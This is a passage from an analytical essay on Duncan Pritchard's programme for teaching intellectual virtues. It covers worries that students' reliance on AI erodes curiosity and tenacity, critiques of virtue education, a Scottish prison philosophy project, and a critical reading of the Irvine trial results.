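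This worry is surprising given Pritchard's 2014 paper, where he took the fact that a calculator could become part of a pupil's thinking as a reason not to judge her by her unaided abilities. In the talk, the problem is worse because AI will become part of students' thinking. Pritchard can reconcile the two positions if unaided reasoning matters mainly as practice for the virtues. A pupil who stops doing long division by hand probably misses little of that practice, but a student who stops reading and arguing misses a great deal.

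Pritchard makes this connection in an undated interview with James. Writing an essay involves thinking, reading, reasoning and arguing, all of which he considers crucial for developing intellectual virtue. AI can produce the essay without the student doing any of these. She can't off-load her curiosity or tenacity to the AI, but she loses an occasion to exercise them, and virtues fade without exercise.

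Pritchard also makes a more general argument, which the interview links to his paper "Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will". Agentic AI systems plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Pritchard says that people normally become smarter with technology by using their executive abilities, including the virtues, to coordinate what they off-load. A student with a calculator, for example, still decides which sum to do. He argues that these abilities cannot themselves be off-loaded because they do the coordinating, and he agrees with James that getting AI to do this high-level work would undermine our cognitive powers.

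This shows that a person must stay in charge of a device for it to extend her thinking, but not that she will. A student can ask an agent for a report and let it choose the question, the sources and the argument. Turner considers a similar claim by J. Adam Carter, that off-loading cannot go "all the way down" because people must still manage their devices. Turner replies that managing a device often takes far less effort than the work it replaces, and will take even less as devices become more autonomous. If so, managing devices may not give students enough practice to maintain their virtues.

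Turner also helps explain why AI might do harm where calculators did not. On Turner's account, off-loading threatens the virtues when it becomes excessive, which depends on how often people use a device and how many kinds of task they give it. People use a calculator occasionally and for one kind of task, whereas neuromedia could help with memory, planning, decisions and communication all day long. Turner wrote about neuromedia, but a general-purpose AI is more like neuromedia than like a calculator.

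Turner's main example is John, who has to write an academic paper and lets his mind wander whenever the work gets hard. A neuromedia device finds his sources, condenses them and drafts an outline, so he daydreams less and finishes sooner. Turner argues that John has become more efficient but not more persevering, because perseverance is a disposition to overcome obstacles and the device has removed them. Turner accepts, however, that John could hand only the dull work to the device and persevere with something more worthwhile, and he doesn't claim to know how many obstacles a person needs. The harm therefore depends on how people use the technology, which makes the "will" in Pritchard's title too strong. In the interview, Pritchard qualifies the claim, saying that AI will make us stupider unless we keep doing the things that cultivate our virtues.

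### The evidence for decay

The abstract of Pritchard's talk cites a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, as evidence that unaided abilities may degrade. The researchers divided 54 participants from the Boston area into three groups, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity over three sessions. Connectivity between brain regions was strongest in the unaided group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

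Those results show that people engaged less with their essays while they had help, which is different from losing an ability. A fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and former unaided writers used ChatGPT, bears more directly on whether people lost an ability. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement. But only 18 people took part in that session, and the whole study covered a few months and a single kind of task. It also did not measure curiosity, humility or love of truth, so it cannot show that anyone's virtues declined.

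Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish the loss of skills from the loss of basic cognitive abilities. They consider the worry about skills well grounded but are less sure that off-loading to AI erodes basic abilities, which seem to resist substantial change. Research on cognitive training, for example, has generally found that practice improves performance on the task practised but does not bring broad improvements. AI is therefore less likely to damage something as basic as students' memory. The same finding raises a question for Pritchard, whose argument requires that writing essays develop traits students will carry into the rest of their lives. Traits of character may develop differently from basic abilities, but the study of essay writing gives no evidence that they do.

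### Using AI for practice

Pritchard thinks an app could teach skills that the intellectual virtues require, but that pupils would still have to supply the reflection and the motivation themselves. In the neuromedia paper, he imagines such an app for pupils who look up one answer and stop. Pupils would build chains of questions from a starting question, and teachers would grade how stimulating the chains were. The app would use those grades to identify which pupils inquire well. Anyone who later searched for the same thing could see what good inquirers had asked next.

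Naeem (2025), in *Teaching Skills and Intellectual Virtues with Generative AI*, proposes an AI tutor for elementary schools that is similar in spirit. It asks the child a series of questions, each responding to her last answer, and then lets her lead while it keeps her on the subject. It might ask what a city would look like if gravity were weak, or press her for a second answer and her reasons for it. It would also tell stories about characters who show particular virtues, to arouse the curiosity that might lead a child to want those virtues. The proposal fits Pritchard's limit, because Naeem agrees that a skill without the right motive is not yet a virtue. Naeem describes a design but reports no trial of it, so it is unknown whether children would come to love the truth this way.

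Cassinadri suggests exercises with ordinary chatbots. For example, students could ask ChatGPT for several applications of a concept, then rank them and defend the ranking, so that the chatbot supplies the examples and the students evaluate them. He also describes a "zero trust" approach, in which an educational AI deliberately gives students some false information to find and criticise. He wrote about GPT-3.5, which often made mistakes, and suggests that if later models make fewer, students could compare a flawless answer with a flawed one and explain the difference. However, they could ask another chatbot to write the explanation. His proposal that students report and justify how they used the tool has the same weakness, unless a teacher also questions them in person.

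## Teaching intellectual virtue: method, criticism and measured results

A teacher who questions a student in person can also set an example by admitting ignorance or going back over a doubtful step. Pritchard's method depends on such examples because he thinks nobody can learn a virtue from a manual.

### How a teacher passes on a virtue

In *Education as the Social Cultivation of Intellectual Virtue*, Croce and Pritchard describe a method that many virtue theorists share. The teacher starts by explaining the virtues, so that students have words for them. Students then learn mostly from role models and from chances to recognise and practise virtuous behaviour. They also have to reflect. A student might admire a classmate for speaking up when everyone else stayed quiet, but may need the teacher's help to see why this was intellectually courageous and to want to do the same.

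Rules can't replace this process, because a virtue requires judgement about the situation. Someone who ignores other people's advice may be showing courage or taking a foolish risk, depending on how good the advice is.

Role models don't have to be perfect. Croce and Pritchard think flaws can even help, since students may find a flawless thinker discouraging and can learn from someone's struggle with a weakness. Students know some of their role models personally, such as teachers and classmates, and read about others, including fictional characters. A biography can show how someone became a good thinker over many years. But a teacher who knows her students can encourage or correct each of them, and they may pick up her attitudes by spending time with her. Croce and Pritchard also cite a study in which relatable moral role models changed students' behaviour more than remote ones did, and they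 expect the same of intellectual role models. They add that personal contact may matter more in teaching intellectual virtue than in moral education, because most people can name someone morally brave but would struggle to name someone intellectually brave.

For these reasons, Croce and Pritchard call the acquisition of intellectual virtue essentially social. Most of the reasons support only the weaker claim that it goes better with personal contact. The stronger claim depends on their view that a beginner can't learn from a figure in a book unless an educator guides her, which they defend mainly by asking how else she could learn. The stronger claim also fits poorly with Pritchard's own programme at Irvine, which relies on online modules with recorded videos. Croce and Pritchard count the Irvine academics it profiles as personal role models because students can meet them, but students who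 only watch the videos don't meet them.

### Does "be virtuous" tell anyone what to do?

Kotzee, Carter and Siegel, in *Educating for Intellectual Virtue*, describe themselves as two cautious supporters and one gentle critic of the virtue approach. They argue that its teaching method gives too little guidance:

1. If intellectual virtue is the primary aim of education, teachers should organise their work around it and put it first when aims conflict. They therefore need an effective way to teach it.
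2. Virtue theorists say that no rules specify virtuous thinking, because it depends on the person and the situation. Teachers have to rely on examples and practice.
3. An example doesn't tell a student what to do unless she already knows what her role model would do in her place.
4. Critical thinking has principles that a teacher can explain step by step, an established curriculum and good tests.
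5. Teachers should therefore give priority to critical thinking.

To illustrate the third step, they imagine a teacher who tells her class about the intellectual courage of Copernicus, Jenner and Curie, shows courage herself and gives them plenty of practice. If the students still don't have a single courageous thought, she has no more specific advice to give them. Imitation can also be the wrong policy. A politician who knows that he exaggerates whenever he improvises might do best to brush off a journalist's question, although a virtuous person would discuss it openly. A student who has skipped the class on a method she needs for her logic test gets no help from asking what a virtuous student would do, because a virtuous student would have gone to the class.

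Critical thinking seems to do better on the well-known Linda puzzle. After reading a description of Linda, many people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. A teacher can explain that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone, and students can then look out for the same mistake elsewhere. If the teacher only modelled correct reasoning about Linda, students might not see what made it correct.

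Jason Baehr gives the best reply, arguing that intellectual virtue includes both the ability to reason well and the motivation to do so. A teacher who aims at virtue can therefore teach the probability rule like any other teacher. Kotzee and colleagues answer that this concedes too much. If the principles of logic determine what good thinking is, good thinking doesn't depend on the person or the situation, and students can learn it by direct instruction. Critical thinking would again be the main thing to teach.

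This answer conflates two questions. Logic determines whether an argument is valid, whoever puts it forward, but it doesn't by itself determine how long a historian should keep looking for a missing letter or when a doctor should stop trusting her first diagnosis. Those decisions can depend on the situation even though validity doesn't. A teacher may also spend most of her time on something other than her ultimate aim, as a music teacher may spend most of a lesson on scales.

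Siegel's side has a similar problem. In a note, Kotzee and colleagues say that critical thinking includes a "critical spirit", a set of dispositions, habits of mind and character traits. A teacher can explain the rule about Linda in ten minutes, but that won't give a student the habit of applying it when nobody is marking her work. If critical thinking includes this habit, teaching it probably requires examples and practice too.

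The criticism still applies to anyone who would teach virtue without teaching reasoning. Axtell (2024) argues similarly in *A Deweyan Critique of the Critical Thinking versus Character Education Debate* that words for virtues need to guide action in this way only if character education displaces critical thinking. Kotzee and colleagues also say that the assessment of virtue is decades behind the assessment of critical thinking, and Baehr's reply does not change that.

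### The worry about indoctrination

A teacher who chooses which traits to praise and which people to hold up as role models has a good deal of power over her students. If most of those role models come from one political or religious group, students may absorb the group's outlook along with the virtues. Pritchard replied to Siegel that such education doesn't tell students what to think. Axtell finds this hard to reconcile with Pritchard's statement that the approach includes a conception of "how the students ought to be and what values they should have".

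Axtell's more original objection is that someone can change what a word like "humility" covers while keeping the approval attached to it, and students may not notice. His example is Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which he reads as treating deference to one's own religious tradition as an expression of intellectual humility. Humility ordinarily means admitting one's limitations, but a student who accepted the new definition might come to see her doubts as arrogance.

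The definitions at Irvine could be stretched in a similar way. Pritchard tells James that intellectual humility involves being aware of one's fallibility and therefore being willing to learn from other people's expertise and experience. A lecturer could easily turn this into a duty to defer to experts. The programme offers some protection by also teaching tenacity, which Pritchard explains in LearningWell's *Knowledge and Virtue at the University of California, Irvine* as standing by your views while staying alert to the possibility that you are wrong. According to Croce and Pritchard, the programme also chose its role models with racial and gender diversity in mind. That addresses the narrow choice of role models, but the definitions can still be stretched. To guard against this, students need to argue about what the words mean, so Axtell wants character education to come with consistent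 critical thinking. He thinks that whether it does depends largely on the particular programme and the people who teach it.

### Philosophy in Scottish prisons

Pritchard first tried his approach with adults in prison. In 2014, he and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh adapted an online introduction to philosophy for prisoners, who had limited access to technology. The university's *Philosophy in Prisons* describes a seven-week course at Low Moss, a men's prison, and Cornton Vale, a women's prison. Tutorials on questions such as "What is knowledge?" alternated with a form of group discussion called Community of Philosophical Inquiry. A tutor would start the discussion with a text or image, such as Bertrand Russell's remark that cultivating a mind may not be the same as producing a useful citizen. Prisoners could not talk about themselves or use the word "I", which kept them focused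 on the ideas.

In a later paper on prison education, Pritchard explains why such discussions might develop virtues. He distinguishes teaching philosophy as a subject from teaching it as a "sensibility", a kind of critical expertise, and argues that the second fits the goal of developing intellectual character.

The evidence for the project's effects is testimony. The researchers interviewed the prisoners in small groups after the course, and prisoners said they had learnt to listen carefully and to respect the person they were talking to. Some said that misunderstandings had led to the violence that put them in prison. Prison teachers noticed that prisoners coped better with disagreement. *Educating for the intellectual virtues*, which the University of Edinburgh submitted to a national assessment of research, reports that the project grew to 5 of Scotland's 15 prisons and about 130 prisoners.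 It also quotes, from Pritchard's own 2019 paper, a prison educator who called the change the biggest they had seen in nearly five years.

These reports make it believable that the prisoners valued the course and that some behaved differently in discussion. But the prisoners had volunteered for it, and the interviews can't show how they would have changed without it. Pritchard reasonably calls the project a pilot study in *Philosophy in Prisons Intellectual Virtue and the Community of Inquiry*. Babri and Ozaki, writing for Irvine, go much further, saying it "drastically improved" prisoners' critical thinking and collaboration. The results also don't favour Pritchard's goal over Siegel's, since Siegel would be equally pleased to see prisoners listening to each other's reasons.

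### The Anteater Virtues

The programme at Irvine takes its name from the university's mascot and teaches four virtues. Besides humility, which he defined for James as above, Pritchard describes them as follows:

- **Curiosity:** a desire for the truth that drives someone to undertake feasible inquiries into important matters.
- **Integrity:** openness and honesty with other people, and honesty with oneself.
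- **Tenacity:** the "grit" to continue an inquiry in the face of obstacles.

Babri and Ozaki date the pilot to 2019. LearningWell gives 2017, but that is the year Pritchard arrived at Irvine, and the first study of the programme was in autumn 2019. All new students now learn about the virtues in short modules at orientation. They can take further modules within their courses or for extra credit, followed by modules related to their degree and a final project on how the virtues apply to their field. The material covers topics such as gullibility and misinformation, and uses Sherlock Holmes, Marie Curie and Desmond Tutu as examples.

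Byrd's *In Pursuit of Scholarly Values* reports that more than 3,000 students had chosen to go beyond orientation by the 2024–25 academic year. From 2025, students who complete the full curriculum receive a certificate and a note on their transcript. Pritchard told LearningWell that the programme was well on its way to reaching 80 per cent of students through general education courses. Hundreds of teaching staff have taken training that includes the virtues, and institutions in Australia, Argentina and Britain have adopted the model. Irvine also offers the material to its students in Californian prisons. These figures show how far the programme has spread, but completing an orientation module does not necessarily make a student more curious.

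### The curiosity pilot

In *Inculcating curiosity*, Orona and Pritchard (2022) studied an early module in two philosophy courses and a nursing course. It contained about two and a half hours of recorded lectures, plus quizzes and activities. Of the 602 students enrolled, 264 took up the module for extra credit and 202 finished it. They answered questionnaires before and after the module. One measured "need for cognition", the tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking, and another the desire for new knowledge.

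Scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations on the first measure and 0.13 on the second. These figures combine the students' answers with a prior estimate of 0.13, which Orona and Pritchard based on studies of how college affects need for cognition. Without the prior, the first figure would have been higher. The study had no control group, and students may become more curious during a term at university anyway. Orona and Pritchard estimate that this would account for only about 0.04 standard deviations, and accept that their design can't establish cause. Students may also have given more enthusiastic answers because they knew what the module was for.

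Croce and Pritchard cite this study as showing that students improved consistently across demographic groups. But the group comparison that Orona and Pritchard describe concerned students' satisfaction with the module, not growth in their curiosity.

### The randomised trial

Orona, Pritchard and colleagues (2024) ran a much stronger test between spring 2021 and spring 2022, using modules on all four virtues. Students again took part for extra credit. The researchers randomly assigned students within each course to either the virtue modules or extra course-related material. Of 806 students who consented, 424 provided usable data. Before and after the modules, students rated how well statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" described them.

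The table gives the effect of the modules on the change in students' scores, in standard deviations. The last column gives the part of the effect that a second analysis attributed to learning about virtue.

| Virtue | Effect | 95% interval | Through learning about virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Tenacity | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Humility | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.26 | 0.16 |
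| Integrity | −0.02 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.22 |

The gains in curiosity and tenacity are close to the average of 0.24 that a review found for character education programmes. But both intervals come very near zero, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes. The trial found no clear effect on humility or integrity. Orona and colleagues suggest that humility scores may have had little room to rise because students already rated themselves highly.

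The second analysis tested the philosopher Lorraine Besser's theory that people acquire a virtue by learning what it is, why it matters and how to practise it. The modules had a large effect, about 0.72 standard deviations, on how much students said they had learnt about these things. Students who reported more of this learning also tended to gain more in virtue, and the modules had a significant indirect effect, through this learning, on all four virtues.

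This evidence is weaker than the random assignment might suggest, because the researchers assigned students to modules but could not control how much they learned from them. They also measured the learning only at the end, in the same survey as the virtues. A student who liked the modules, or who tends to choose the top of any scale, could score highly on both. The problem is clearest for integrity: if learning about virtue really raised it by 0.22, something else about the modules must have cancelled the gain.

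The trial also found no effect on course grades. Orona and colleagues did not expect one, since the control group had received extra course material. Byrd reports, without giving figures, that participants "achieve more academically", but the trial doesn't support that. Pritchard told Silva that many studies link this kind of education to better academic performance, though he told James that these studies mostly concern schools.

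### What the questionnaires miss

Random assignment removes much of the problem of self-selection, because both groups in the trial had volunteered. The trial doesn't show how the modules would affect students who would never volunteer, and nearly half of those who consented dropped out of the analysis. Self-report is a more serious limitation. The modules teach that curiosity and tenacity are admirable, so students may describe themselves more favourably afterwards without thinking any differently. They could also rate themselves lower on humility if learning what it demands makes them realise how little of it they have.

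The need for cognition scale measures whether people enjoy thinking hard. Even honest answers wouldn't show whether they love the truth, which is what Pritchard cares about most. The lawyer in his example, who thinks hard only to win cases, could get an excellent score. None of the published effects therefore shows that students came to love the truth.

Pritchard is an author of both studies, and Richard Arum, whose research group at Irvine evaluates the programme, is an author of the trial. Their involvement matters more for the choice of measures and the university's description of the findings than for the trial's main comparison, where they used random assignment and reported the null results. Arum is cautious, telling LearningWell that large public universities are "very noisy places" where it is hard to get anyone's attention. An independent team could add observations of behaviour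 and a later follow-up, which the trial lacked. Pritchard has told LearningWell that what students learn will stay with them for life, but on his own theory, virtues fade unless people keep cultivating them.

Students' use of AI may be the most useful behaviour to observe, since Pritchard fears that they will hand over to it the work through which they develop virtues. A $500,000 grant from the John Templeton Foundation funds research on this question. In 2025, Pritchard told Silva that his team was studying whether students who had taken part in the programme were more likely to use AI with integrity. He called the early indications promising but gave no figures.

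The earlier trial offers little help in predicting the answer. The researchers dropped poorly fitting items from their integrity scale, and those that remained covered only whether students would speak up about other people's dishonesty or deception. Students who would do so could still submit essays written by AI, and students who write every word themselves could score low because they are too shy to confront a classmate. A survey about cheating would also depend on cheats answering honestly. It would be more informative to assign students to the modules at random, then compare their drafts or ask them in person to explain what they have written.
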